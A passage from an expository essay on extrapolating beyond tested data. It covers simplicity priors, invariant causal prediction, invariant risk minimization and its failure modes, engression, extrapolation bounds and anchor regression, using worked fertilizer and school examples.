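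Whether a relation is a straight line depends on what one chooses to measure. Suppose a car weighing 1 tonne uses 5 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, and a car weighing 2 tonnes uses 10. A straight line through these two points predicts 20 litres for a 4-tonne car, which is 5 kilometres per litre. If the same data are recorded as kilometres per litre, the two cars score 20 and 10, and a straight line through those points predicts −10 kilometres per litre for the 4-tonne car. The second prediction is absurd, but we need to know something about cars to reject it, because both lines fit the two measurements exactly.

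Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. This describes what people do quite well, but it is less useful for deciding how far to push a proxy, since a relation that has long predicted well at ordinary values can still fail at extreme ones. Past experience also doesn't always favour the plainer hypothesis. Nobody knows how a date could turn emeralds blue, but people know many ways in which too much of something can stop it working.

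In strict logic, this reasoning undermines all prediction, including the prediction that the next pupil who studies for 6 hours will do about as well as the last one. David Hume argued that every inference from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that people rely on this assumption out of habit, without a rational justification. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he could have called the assumption a postulate of simplicity.

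Still, predicting the average score at 40 hours takes stronger assumptions than predicting it at 6 hours. If the relation is continuous and stays the same over time, and the school knows the average score at values arbitrarily close to 6 hours on both sides, then those averages determine the average at 6 hours. The school has no data near 40 hours, so continuity alone allows any score there.

### Are simple curves more likely to be true?

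Most people who see points along a straight line would bet that the line continues. They might accept everything above and still think that a sudden bend is possible but unlikely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* reports that some philosophers regard a bias towards simpler hypotheses as a fundamental part of inductive reasoning.

Bayes' rule shows what such a preference contributes. For two rival laws,

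odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under law 1 / probability of the data under law 2)

If the straight law and the bent law agree everywhere in the tested range, they give any data from that range the same probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1. Someone who starts out thinking the straight law is nine times as likely as the bent one will still think so after a thousand trials in that range.

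The trials can make the straight law much more credible, so it is easy to miss that they don't favor it over laws that bend only outside the range. Suppose a researcher initially gives the straight law a probability of 9 percent, the laws that bend only outside the range 1 percent, and all other laws together 90 percent. If the trials rule out all the others, the straight law rises to 90 percent and the bent laws rise to 10 percent. The straight law is still nine times as probable as the bent laws, just as it was before the trials.

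A preference for simplicity therefore supplies the prior odds or, in the terms of Christiansen and colleagues, a smaller set of functions to choose from. It does not show that those odds are accurate. Sober (1998) argues in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)* that it is obvious why people find simple theories attractive and convenient, but puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth.

Statisticians have a good way to choose between curves inside the tested range. Measurements contain noise, and a curve with many adjustable numbers can follow the noise instead of the underlying relation. Researchers can check for this by fitting each curve to part of the data and testing it on the rest, where the simpler curve often does better. But both parts come from the same range, so a curve can pass every such check and still go wrong just past the last data point.

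A better defence relies on experience with other relations. If linear relations in a field have usually stayed linear when researchers tested them over a wider range, that is evidence that the next one will too. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely those relations resemble the new one.

The assumption that a line continues beyond the tested range can be tested. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, writes that nobody can infer causes from purely observational data without some unfalsifiable assumptions. By contrast, one trial at 40 hours could refute the claim that scores keep rising in a straight line. But someone has to run that trial, and it would show only what happens at 40 hours, not at 80.

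Sometimes what people know about a subject counts against the simpler curve. Suppose a biologist puts 1,000 bacteria in a flask and finds that they double every hour. The simplest law is exponential growth, which has two adjustable numbers, the starting population and the growth rate. Logistic growth has a third, the largest population the flask can support. If that is 10 million, the two laws predict 32,000 and about 31,900 bacteria after five hours, a difference that would be smaller than the counting error. After twenty hours, the exponential law predicts more than a billion bacteria, and the logistic law about 9.9 million. The biologist can reject the exponential law at five hours, or even before she counts any bacteria, because she knows the food in the flask is limited.

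## How many environments does it take to tell an invariant feature from a spurious one?

The school knew that study raises scores, and the agronomist knew that fertilizer raises yield, but often nobody knows which measured features cause the outcome. A prediction that relies on the wrong ones can be as useless for control as the barometer's reading. A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the data, but its link to the outcome changes between environments. A natural approach is to collect data in several environments and keep only the features whose link never changes. How many environments this takes depends heavily on what one assumes about them, since two are enough in some models and even infinitely many are not enough in others.

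### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It takes an outcome, a set of candidate features and data from several environments. For each subset of the features, it tests whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It reports only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

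If no environment changes how the outcome responds to its direct causes, the full set of those causes should pass the test. The procedure reports only features that belong to every passing subset, so it can report a feature that isn't a direct cause only if the test wrongly rejects the full set. It may still miss some causes or report nothing.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that if the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets of features are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant set but not the only one, since adding an irrelevant feature doesn't make the relation less stable.

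The tested environments must differ in two ways, and either requirement can fail without the other. First, the relation between the spurious feature and the outcome must vary. Suppose farms hire trucks at harvest, roughly one for every ten tonnes of grain. Fertilizer dose and truck count together predict the yield better than dose alone, and the prediction is stable if farms in every tested region follow the same hiring rule. A region with larger trucks would be needed to expose truck count as spurious. Second, the causes must vary. If every tested region gets the same rain, a subset of features without rainfall can pass the test, and the procedure then leaves rainfall out although the crop needs it.

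Invariant causal prediction still does not select trucks as a cause, because it keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. Dose passes alone and also passes together with trucks, so only dose is in both sets. But someone who chose the passing set with the best predictions would include trucks, and a program that maximized the predicted yield would then hire trucks.

### Invariant risk minimization

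Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each one, so thirty variables give more than a billion. In a photograph the variables are pixels, and no single pixel makes it a picture of a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method (IRM) that learns its own features. Its hypothetical example uses photographs of cows from two countries, with 80 percent of the cows on green pasture in one and 90 percent in the other. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries but not equally strong, whereas cows have the same shape everywhere.

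IRM splits the prediction into two steps. A feature map Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the problem is

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment e

If Φ includes the background, the best w gives green more weight in the second country than in the first, so no single w is best in both. The constraint should therefore force Φ to drop the background. Without the constraint, this is ordinary training, which minimizes the total error (empirical risk minimization). *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that the constraint has no effect when there is only one environment.

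The constraint contains a separate optimization problem for each environment, which makes it hard to solve. A practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ gives the prediction directly, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If multiplying every prediction by 1.01 or 0.99 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

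The hope was that a few moderately different environments would be enough to predict well in very different ones. In one example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both. If someone now sets X₂ to a million, a predictor that relies on X₂ is wrong by roughly 900,000 or more, while the predictor based on X₁ works as before. (This assumes that the effect of X₁ stays linear outside the tested range.)

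Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 by training a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict at most 75 percent of them. The colour matched the label in 80 and 90 percent of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10 percent in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training but 17.1 percent in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent in the test. A network given only grey images got 73.0 percent in the test, so IRMv1 had learned to mostly ignore colour.

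This result is less impressive than it looks. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the original team chose IRMv1's settings partly by their performance in the test environment, which gave IRMv1 a significant advantage over ordinary training. Someone facing a new environment could not choose settings this way.

### More environments than spurious dimensions

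For linear features, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all others if there are enough training environments and they are not too alike. The proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of observed dimensions and r is the number the feature map keeps. If the map keeps two of ten dimensions, that means at least 14 environments.

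Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a simpler threshold and also showed what happens below it. In their model each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The invariant features scatter around y times a fixed mean, which is the same in every environment. The spurious features scatter around y times a mean that differs between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each environment, which removes sampling error from the problem. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns E training environments and dₑ spurious dimensions:

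- If E is greater than dₑ, then, apart from degenerate cases, every linear feature map that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features.
- If E is at most dₑ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some linear feature map satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor.

With eight spurious dimensions, it takes nine environments to tell invariant features from spurious ones. With fewer, invariant risk minimization (IRM) fails even with perfect optimization, because it selects the feature map with the lowest error among those its invariance constraint permits.

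Two spurious features and two environments are enough to see how this happens. Let both features have variance 1 and be independent of each other once the label is known. For cases with label +1, their means are (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, and for label −1 the signs are reversed. Each feature on its own is plainly unstable, since it predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. Now combine them with the weights (2, 1)/√5. The combination has a mean of

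- (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/√5 = 0.894 in the first environment
- (2 × 0 + 1 × 2)/√5 = 0.894 in the second

The combination's variance is 1 in both environments, so its relation to the label is the same in both, and no amount of data from them will reveal a difference. In a third environment with means (−1, −1), the combination has a mean of −3/√5 ≈ −1.342, and a high value now predicts the label −1.

To see why IRM selects the combination, add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and let both labels be equally common. The best predictor for each choice of features then has these accuracies:

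| Features in use | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Spurious combination only | 81% | 81% | 9% |
| Both | 91% | 91% | 44% |

All three rows satisfy IRM's constraint in the two training environments. IRM selects the last row because it has the lowest error there, but in the third environment that row is less accurate than chance. If the invariant feature were weaker, with a mean of 0.5, it would be right only 69 percent of the time, and the spurious combination alone would have a lower training error. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues covers such cases, in which a predictor that uses no invariant features has the lower error.

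A third training environment usually removes the problem. If the environment with means (−1, −1) had been in the training data, no combination of the two spurious features would have had the same nonzero mean in all three. But an environment with means (0.5, 1) would not have helped, because the combination has a mean of 0.894 there too, as it does at every point on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 2). Adding more environments on that line would not help, however many there were. The theorem excludes these degenerate cases. They are rare if the means vary at random, but people who collect data don't choose environments at random, and hospitals in one country or users of one product may well differ in only a few ways.

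Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than there are available environments. With too few environments, invariant causal prediction tends to report too few features, whereas IRM uses too many. Reporting too few is much safer for someone about to optimize a proxy.

### Nonlinear features

In the linear case, each new environment removes one way of combining the spurious features, so with enough environments, none remain. Theorem 6.1 shows that this reasoning fails when the feature map can be nonlinear.

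The proof constructs a predictor that behaves well almost everywhere in the training data. Think of each case as a point in the space of spurious features, and draw balls around the centres of the training environments. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside, it uses everything, exactly as ordinary training would. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the points from an environment lie at about the same distance from its centre, so balls of moderate size contain almost all the training data. The share outside is at most

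exp(−dₑ × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

where each spurious feature has variance 1 and the balls have radius √(ε × dₑ), with ε greater than 1. For ε = 2 and 100 spurious dimensions, the radius is about 14 and the share is at most 4 in a million. With 400 dimensions it is about 2 in 10²². Among ten thousand training cases with 100 spurious dimensions, there would probably not be one on which this predictor differs from the truly invariant one. IRMv1's penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so it is practically zero.

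Suppose there are five training environments, and a new environment's centre is at least 45 away from every old centre and from each old centre's mirror image (the centre for the other label). By the theorem's bound, more than 99.9 percent of the new cases fall outside every ball, where the predictor relies on the spurious features again. If the correlation between those features and the label has reversed strongly enough, and the training environments were fairly similar to one another, the predictor is wrong at least about 97 percent of the time.

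This resembles the curve that bends just outside the data, except that here the predictor changes which features it uses. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on IRMv1's objective, but not that training a real network would produce one. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the feature map can in effect memorize them. Environments that covered the whole space would rule out the construction, but Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that ordinary training should then do just as well, making IRM unnecessary.

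### Two environments and a faulty penalty

More encouragingly, the IRM team had found that two environments were often enough in its experiments. The coloured digits roughly fit the rule of Rosenfeld and colleagues that environments must outnumber spurious dimensions, since there were two environments and colour is a single spurious dimension. The team's other experiment fits less well. With ten spurious dimensions and only three training environments, IRM still estimated the true coefficients more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. The environments in that experiment differed only in their noise levels, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues let the spurious means of each environment point in an unrelated direction. The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways they can differ.

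Kamath and colleagues then showed that IRM can fail for reasons other than a shortage of environments. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and considered all environments in which the digit is equally reliable and only the colour's reliability varies. If a predictor is invariant across two of these environments, it is invariant across all of them. Given any two, the original version of IRM finds the predictor that uses only the digit.

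IRMv1's penalty does not always lead there. Suppose the digit matches the label in 90 percent of cases, while the colour matches it in 80 percent of cases in one training environment and 75 percent in the other. The table gives the average loss (half the squared error). IRMv1 becomes the linear version of IRM when λ is infinitely large.

| Method | Colour matches in 80% | Colour matches in 75% | Colour matches in 10% (test) |
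|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its choice stays the same no matter how many environments are added in which the colour matches in more than 72 percent of cases.

The penalty fails here because it only measures whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would help. The faulty predictor gives 0.956 when digit and colour both indicate the label +1, and 0.294 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. The correct averages are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment, and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. In both environments, the predictor is too high in the first case and too low in the second. These errors cancel when the penalty averages over all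 cases, so the penalty is zero even though the correct averages differ between environments. The original constraint would have ruled out this predictor because it requires the correct average at each value of the prediction separately.

The damage in this example is limited to confidence, since every method except the constant one still picks the label that the digit indicates. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of the coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. But errors in confidence matter when the output is used as a proxy score, because an optimizer will find the inputs where that score is too high.

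Several invariant predictors can satisfy even the correct constraint. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which one has a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

They also asked when a few environments determine all the rest. Suppose each setting of a dial θ, from 0 to 1, fixes an environment. If the environments change continuously with θ, knowing every setting between 0 and ¼ perfectly may not be enough, because the pattern can change direction after that. If they change analytically, almost any two settings are enough for the original IRM, at least when inputs and outputs take finitely many values. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is determined everywhere by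 its behaviour on any short stretch. The bent fertilizer law is not analytic, because it joins two different formulas at a dose of 5, so assuming that the environments change analytically rules out such bends.

### Does it beat ordinary training?

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, later used a common set of tests, DomainBed, to compare IRM with many other methods for coping with new environments. Kamath and colleagues report that ordinary training performed as well as the best of these methods when it used current networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples).

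Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, offer a plausible explanation based on two kinds of problem. In the first kind, the inputs change between environments but their relation to the label does not. Ordinary training and IRM then approach the same answer, and neither needs clearly less data. In the second kind, a feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. Ordinary training then stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can come close to the right predictor. Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of the coloured digits. IRM did much better than ordinary training on the three versions of the second kind and about equally well on the one of the first kind. People usually label photographs by looking at them, so many image collections probably belong to the first kind, where IRM has little advantage.

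A developer would therefore need to know how the spurious correlations arise before choosing a method. The guarantee for IRM also requires many environments. For polynomial models of degree p in n dimensions, the number Ahuja and colleagues require grows like nᵖ. With ten dimensions, that is on the order of a hundred environments for quadratic models and a thousand for cubic ones.

Newer papers make the conditions more precise without overturning DomainBed's result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers predictors whose error is the same in every environment. Among these, the predictor based on the true causes alone has the lowest error if the relation is linear, all the causes are observed, the noise is equally strong in every environment, and a system of equations comparing the environments has a single solution. The example with X₁ and X₂ violates the condition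 on noise. Other methods try to work without a record of which environment each case came from. One of them, ZIN, assumes instead that every training environment is a mixture of a fixed number of independent basic ones, as described in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025).

Patel compared several methods on simulated data with 1,000 features, four true causes and five environments. At the largest sample size, invariant causal prediction found half the causes and reported no false ones. A standard regression on the pooled data found all four but also selected six features that were not causes. IRMv1 selected four features, none of them a cause. The comparison used only eight simulated models, and IRMv1 was designed for prediction rather than listing causes, but the difference is large.

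The same study found that tests for invariance can wrongly reject the set of true causes far more often than their nominal error rate implies. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, one natural design rejected the true causes about half the time, and another did so every time. Patel's own design brought the rate down to between 6 and 9 percent. Strong interventions move the environments into different regions of the data, and a test can easily reject because the inputs differ, even when the relation is the same. Environments that differ strongly are the most informative in theory, but they are also the hardest to compare, because two environments can show that a relation is the same only for inputs that occur in both.

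In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "was limited". He blames the difficulty of the optimization and how little information a label contains about the way a predictor reached it. He has sketched, but not tested, an alternative that uses language models. A user would ask a model to answer a medical question as a rheumatologist, then as a haematologist, then as an endocrinologist, and finally to extract what the answers have in common. Written reasoning might reveal reliance on a spurious feature that can't be seen from a label alone, provided the reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

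New environments would then be very easy to produce. But Lopez-Paz warns that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources and cannot expose errors found throughout its training data. More prompts to the same model may be like more environments on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 2), where the spurious combination passes every test.

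## Which assumptions make prediction beyond the tested range possible?

The agronomist's trial stopped at 4 units of fertilizer, so any prediction of the yield at 20 units depends on an assumption about the curve beyond that point. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares how common types of model extrapolate. A linear model continues its line and would predict a yield of 40. A model built from decision trees would predict roughly 8, the yield at the edge of the data. Neural networks can fit the data almost perfectly and still predict almost any value outside the tested range.

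Choosing the assumption openly is safer. Statisticians have proposed several, and the stronger ones give more precise predictions but are more likely to be wrong.

### A known formula

Two points determine a straight line, so someone who knows the law is linear needs no data at 20 units. Christiansen and colleagues generalize this to any set of functions in which two functions that agree on the tested values agree everywhere. If the causal function belongs to such a set, and the data determine it inside the tested range, their Proposition 4.4 guarantees that good prediction is possible however far an intervention moves the variable. The guarantee covers both interventions that remove hidden confounding, as random assignment does, and those that leave it unchanged, such as adding two hours to every pupil's study time.

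The formula can also be a curve, such as a weighted sum of 1, x and x², since the yields at three doses determine the three weights. The much larger set of analytic functions also qualifies, and *ANGLE* (2026) uses it in its method for predicting angles.

All this assumes perfect knowledge of the relation inside the tested range. According to *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026), small errors inside the range can grow much larger outside it, even when the fit is excellent. The table below gives the worst-case error for a polynomial fitted to doses from 0 to 4. It assumes that the true law is a polynomial of the same degree and that the fitted curve is never off by more than 0.01 inside the range.

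| Highest power of x | Largest error at dose 5 | Largest error at dose 10 | Largest error at dose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| x² | 0.035 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| x⁵ | 0.62 | 151 | 9,302 |

The agronomist can tolerate small errors with a straight line, but with a fifth-degree polynomial, an error too small to notice in the field could make her prediction for 20 units useless, even though she has the right kind of formula.

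Christiansen and colleagues also propose a less rigid assumption. The curve may have any smooth shape inside the tested range, but outside it continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. Their method, NILE, estimates such a curve despite hidden confounding. In the school example, it uses homework, which changes study time independently of motivation and affects scores only through study time. NILE looks for a curve whose remaining errors are unrelated to homework. Among the curves that just pass a statistical test for this, it picks the one that fits the scores best.

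In simulations with 200 observations each, a standard method without the straight-line rule did slightly better than NILE inside the range. NILE did better under strong interventions, especially when the upstream variable had a large influence. But every simulated curve continued as a straight line beyond the range, as NILE assumes. The simulations show that NILE works when this assumption is true, but provide no evidence about how often it holds.

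Data from inside the range can refute a formula that applies everywhere. If doses of 0, 2 and 4 had given yields of 0, 4 and 6, the agronomist would have dropped the straight line. But no data from inside the range could refute the rule that the curve continues in a straight line, because that rule concerns only doses outside it. If the bent fertilizer law were true, predictions based on the rule would be badly wrong. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes a similar risk in a simulation with ten data points and a target outside their range. When the true relation was linear, unrestricted reliance on a linear formula gave the smallest error. According to the paper, a little extrapolation should help when the true relation is quadratic, but a lot risks large errors.

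### A limit on the slope

Someone who doesn't know the formula may still know how fast the outcome can change. Suppose the yield is 8 at a dose of 4, the highest dose tested, and each additional unit raises or lowers it by at most 2. Then the yield at 5 lies between 6 and 10. At 20, 16 units past the last test, it lies between 8 − 32 = −24 and 8 + 32 = 40.

Write K for the largest possible slope and δ for the distance from the tested range. Two curves that agree on all tested values can then differ by at most 2δK. Proposition 4.5 of Christiansen and colleagues uses this fact to limit the excess worst-case risk of any predictor from this class that is correct inside the range. If all the interventions remove confounding, the limit is

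4δ²K²

which is the square of 2δK. It comes to 16 at a dose of 5 and 4,096 at a dose of 20. When only some of the interventions remove confounding, the limit gains a further term, 4δK√v, where v is the variance of the noise. Proposition 4.6 covers interventions that leave the confounding in place. For the best predictor under the true model, the limit is then 12δ²K² + 32δK√v. With a noise variance of 1, the three limits at a dose of 5 are 16, 24 and 112.

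A slope limit is most useful close to the data, where it can set a maximum dose. If the farm goes bankrupt at any yield below 5, it should use at most 5.5 units, because the lowest yield the limit allows at that dose is 8 − 2 × 1.5 = 5.

The slope was 2 at every dose tested, so the trial shows that K is at least 2, but it cannot show that the slope stays below any limit at higher doses. Under the bent law, each extra unit lowers the yield by more than 2 once the dose passes 9, and the yield at 20 units is −72.5, far below the supposed minimum of −24. A limit of 13 would have covered the bent law up to 20 units, but the agronomist would then have learned only that the yield at that dose lies between −200 and 216.

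### Using variation already in the data

Sometimes the data contain extreme values that nobody set on purpose. For example, a few pupils may study far longer than their homework requires, and their scores show the effect of studying that long.

Saengkyongam and colleagues build on this. In their model, where an action has a linear effect on an intermediate quantity, average outcomes were not enough to predict the effect of a new action, but records of the intermediate quantity can be. For a school that assigns homework, the method has four steps:

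1. Estimate how many hours of study each assigned hour adds.
2. Subtract that from each pupil's study time. The rest is the pupil's own variation, V.
3. Estimate how the score depends on study time, with a separate term for V to account for motivation.
4. For a new homework load, add its effect to every pupil's V, read the scores off the curve, and take the average.

The last step requires knowing the curve at every study time that the new load would produce. The theory therefore requires V, the pupils' own variation, to have full support, meaning that it can take any value. Bounded variation is not enough. If loads from 0 to 4 hours each add their full length to study time, and V is spread evenly between 0 and 6 hours, the data contain study times from 0 to 10 hours. A load of 5 hours would push the most diligent sixth of the pupils past 10 hours, where there are no scores.

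Bell-shaped variation meets the condition in theory, but extreme cases are rare. If study time varies around the assigned load with a standard deviation of 1 hour, only about one in 3.5 million pupils assigned 4 hours would study for more than 9 hours.

Researchers often cannot record the intermediate quantity directly. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that other measurements can replace it if they completely determine its value. A neural network compresses these measurements into a few features, which are constrained to change linearly, on average, with the action. Under some further conditions, the features match the hidden quantity apart from a shift, a rotation and a stretch, which is enough for the four steps.

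The tests of this method used only simulated data. In each dimension, the training actions lay between −1 and 1 and the test actions between −3 and −1. The method made much smaller errors than a network that predicted the outcome from the action alone, and did about as well as a version that received the true hidden quantity.

The outcome curve no longer has to follow a known formula, but the effect of the action does. Developers can check that this effect is linear among the actions they have tried, but they must assume it stays linear beyond them. If pupils stop doing homework when the load reaches 10 hours, step 4 gives the wrong answer even with a perfect curve for scores.

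Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, does not require measuring the intermediate quantity. For example, a fertilizer spreader may work unevenly, so that a plot with the dial at 3 receives somewhat more or less than 3 units, and nobody measures how much. If the unevenness is the same at every setting, more fertilizer always means more yield, and nothing else affects the yield, then the plots with the highest yields are the ones that received the most. If the yield that marks off the top tenth of plots at setting 3 equals the median yield at setting 3.8, a tenth of the plots at setting 3 must receive at least 0.8 units too much. Because the unevenness is assumed to be the same at setting 4, the yield that marks off the top tenth there is the yield at 4.8 units, even though no plot was set to 4.8.

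The model is yield = g(x + η), which adds the noise η to the setting x before applying the curve g. Most statistical models instead use g(x) + η, which suits errors in measuring the yield at harvest. With such errors, an unusually high yield at setting 4 means only that the measurement was too high.

If g is strictly increasing and the noise η never exceeds some maximum, Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression recovers g up to the highest tested value plus that maximum. More noise therefore extends the range, and if the noise had no maximum, engression would recover the whole curve. If the spreader were off by as much as 2 units, the agronomist could learn the yield at 6, where the bent law predicts 11.5 and the straight law predicts 12.

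The method has to learn the full spread of outcomes at each setting, because the average alone does not contain this information. Engression trains a neural network to generate artificial outcomes and minimizes

average distance between real and artificial outcomes − ½ × average distance between two artificial outcomes

The first part keeps the artificial outcomes close to the real ones, and the second stops them from all collapsing to the median.

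Shen and Meinshausen point out that assuming the curve always rises does not by itself set an upper limit on the yield at 20 units. Someone about to optimize a proxy should also doubt this assumption, since a farmer who knew that more fertilizer always helps would have nothing to fear from a large dose. But the curve only needs to rise near the edge of the data, as far as the noise reaches on either side.

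The position of the noise is harder to check. Where the curve is straight, noise added before the curve is applied can produce the same data as noise added after. Shen and Meinshausen analyzed a case where the noise is added after a quadratic curve and there are data at only two input values. Engression then approaches the straight line through the two points, while ordinary least squares leaves the curve undetermined. The line gives a definite answer, but it has the same weakness as any other linear extrapolation.

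Shen and Meinshausen also trained engression on air-quality data to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's readings. The predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, then began to drift. Predictions from ordinary regression with the same networks scattered widely as soon as they left that range.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, extend the idea to untested combinations. For example, a laboratory may have tested each of two drugs alone at up to 100 milligrams but never both together. Under similar assumptions about the noise, their theory predicts the effect of any combination within those ranges, but not of higher doses. They acknowledge that neither their software nor the original engression software enforces all the assumptions of the corresponding theorems. A good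 result on real data is therefore evidence that the software works in that setting, but the theorems do not guarantee the next result.

### Bounds instead of a prediction

When the data do not determine a value, a method can report a range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the tested range than inside it. In the first-order version, the slope outside stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. The second-order version makes the same assumption about the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The resulting lower and upper bounds coincide inside the tested range and usually spread apart outside it.

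If the assumption holds, the true value lies between the bounds, and narrowing them would require further assumptions. The midpoint has the smallest worst-case squared error of any single prediction. With the usual causal assumptions, the same method works for a dose-response curve, which gives the average outcome when someone sets the dose.

The table applies both versions to the fertilizer example when the bent law is true, so that 20 units would give −72.5.

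| Doses in the trial | What stays within its tested range | Bounds on the yield at 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Slope | 40 to 40 |
| 0 to 4 | Curvature | 40 to 40 |
| 0 to 6 | Slope | 25.5 to 39.5 |
| 0 to 6 | Curvature | −72.5 to 25.5 |

In the shorter trial the slope is 2 everywhere, so both versions give a single wrong value, with no sign of the error. In the longer trial the slope falls from 2 to 1, but the first-order bounds still exclude the true value. The second-order bounds only just include it, because the curvature of the bent law stays at −1 after a dose of 5. (The theory requires the curvature to change continuously, so the jump at 5 would have to be smoothed slightly.) The agronomist cannot tell from her trial which version to use.

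Pfister and Bühlmann also define a score, the distance between the bounds divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They advise caution with single predictions when the score is above 1. The score improves on the distance to the nearest data point because it does not rise for a field with an unusual soil colour if colour makes no difference to the yield. But after the shorter trial, the score for 20 units is 0, the same as for a point that requires no extrapolation, so a low score is reassuring only to someone who already trusts the assumption behind it.

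### A limit on the intervention

People can restrict how far they push instead of assuming more about the curve. Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published a method for this case, anchor regression, in 2021. As Christiansen and colleagues describe it, the method finds the predictor with the lowest worst-case error across all interventions on an upstream variable up to a chosen strength. It requires linear effects, but the data need not determine the causal function.

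In the earlier example with hidden motivation, the causal slope was 5, but a slope of 6 fitted the data better. Now let study time respond linearly to homework, so that a given load shifts it by s hours from the baseline. A predictor with slope b has a mean squared error of

(b − 5)² × s² + (7 − b)²

The first term grows with the shift, while the second comes from motivation and does not depend on the shift. The best slope depends on the largest shift the school plans for.

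| Largest planned shift | Best slope | Error at a shift of 1 hour | Error at 2 hours | Error at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 2 | 5 | 101 |
| 2 hours | 5.4 | 2.72 | 3.2 | 18.56 |
| 10 hours | 5.02 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| No limit (causal slope) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In every row, a school that keeps to its plan predicts better than it would with the causal slope, but one that plans for 2 hours and then shifts study time by 10 predicts much worse. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictor for a planned set of interventions has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's if the actual interventions belong to that set, and that it can do worse if they do not.

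People can control the strength of an intervention, though not the shape of a curve. For example, a school can forbid loads above a certain size. But if it permits loads larger than those already tried, it must still assume that the effects stay linear in that range.

### Extreme value theory and sea defences

Engineers who build sea walls have to extrapolate. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government's Delta Committee recommended that the dikes on the most populous coast withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached in any year. But the usable tide record at Hook of Holland went back only to the 1880s.

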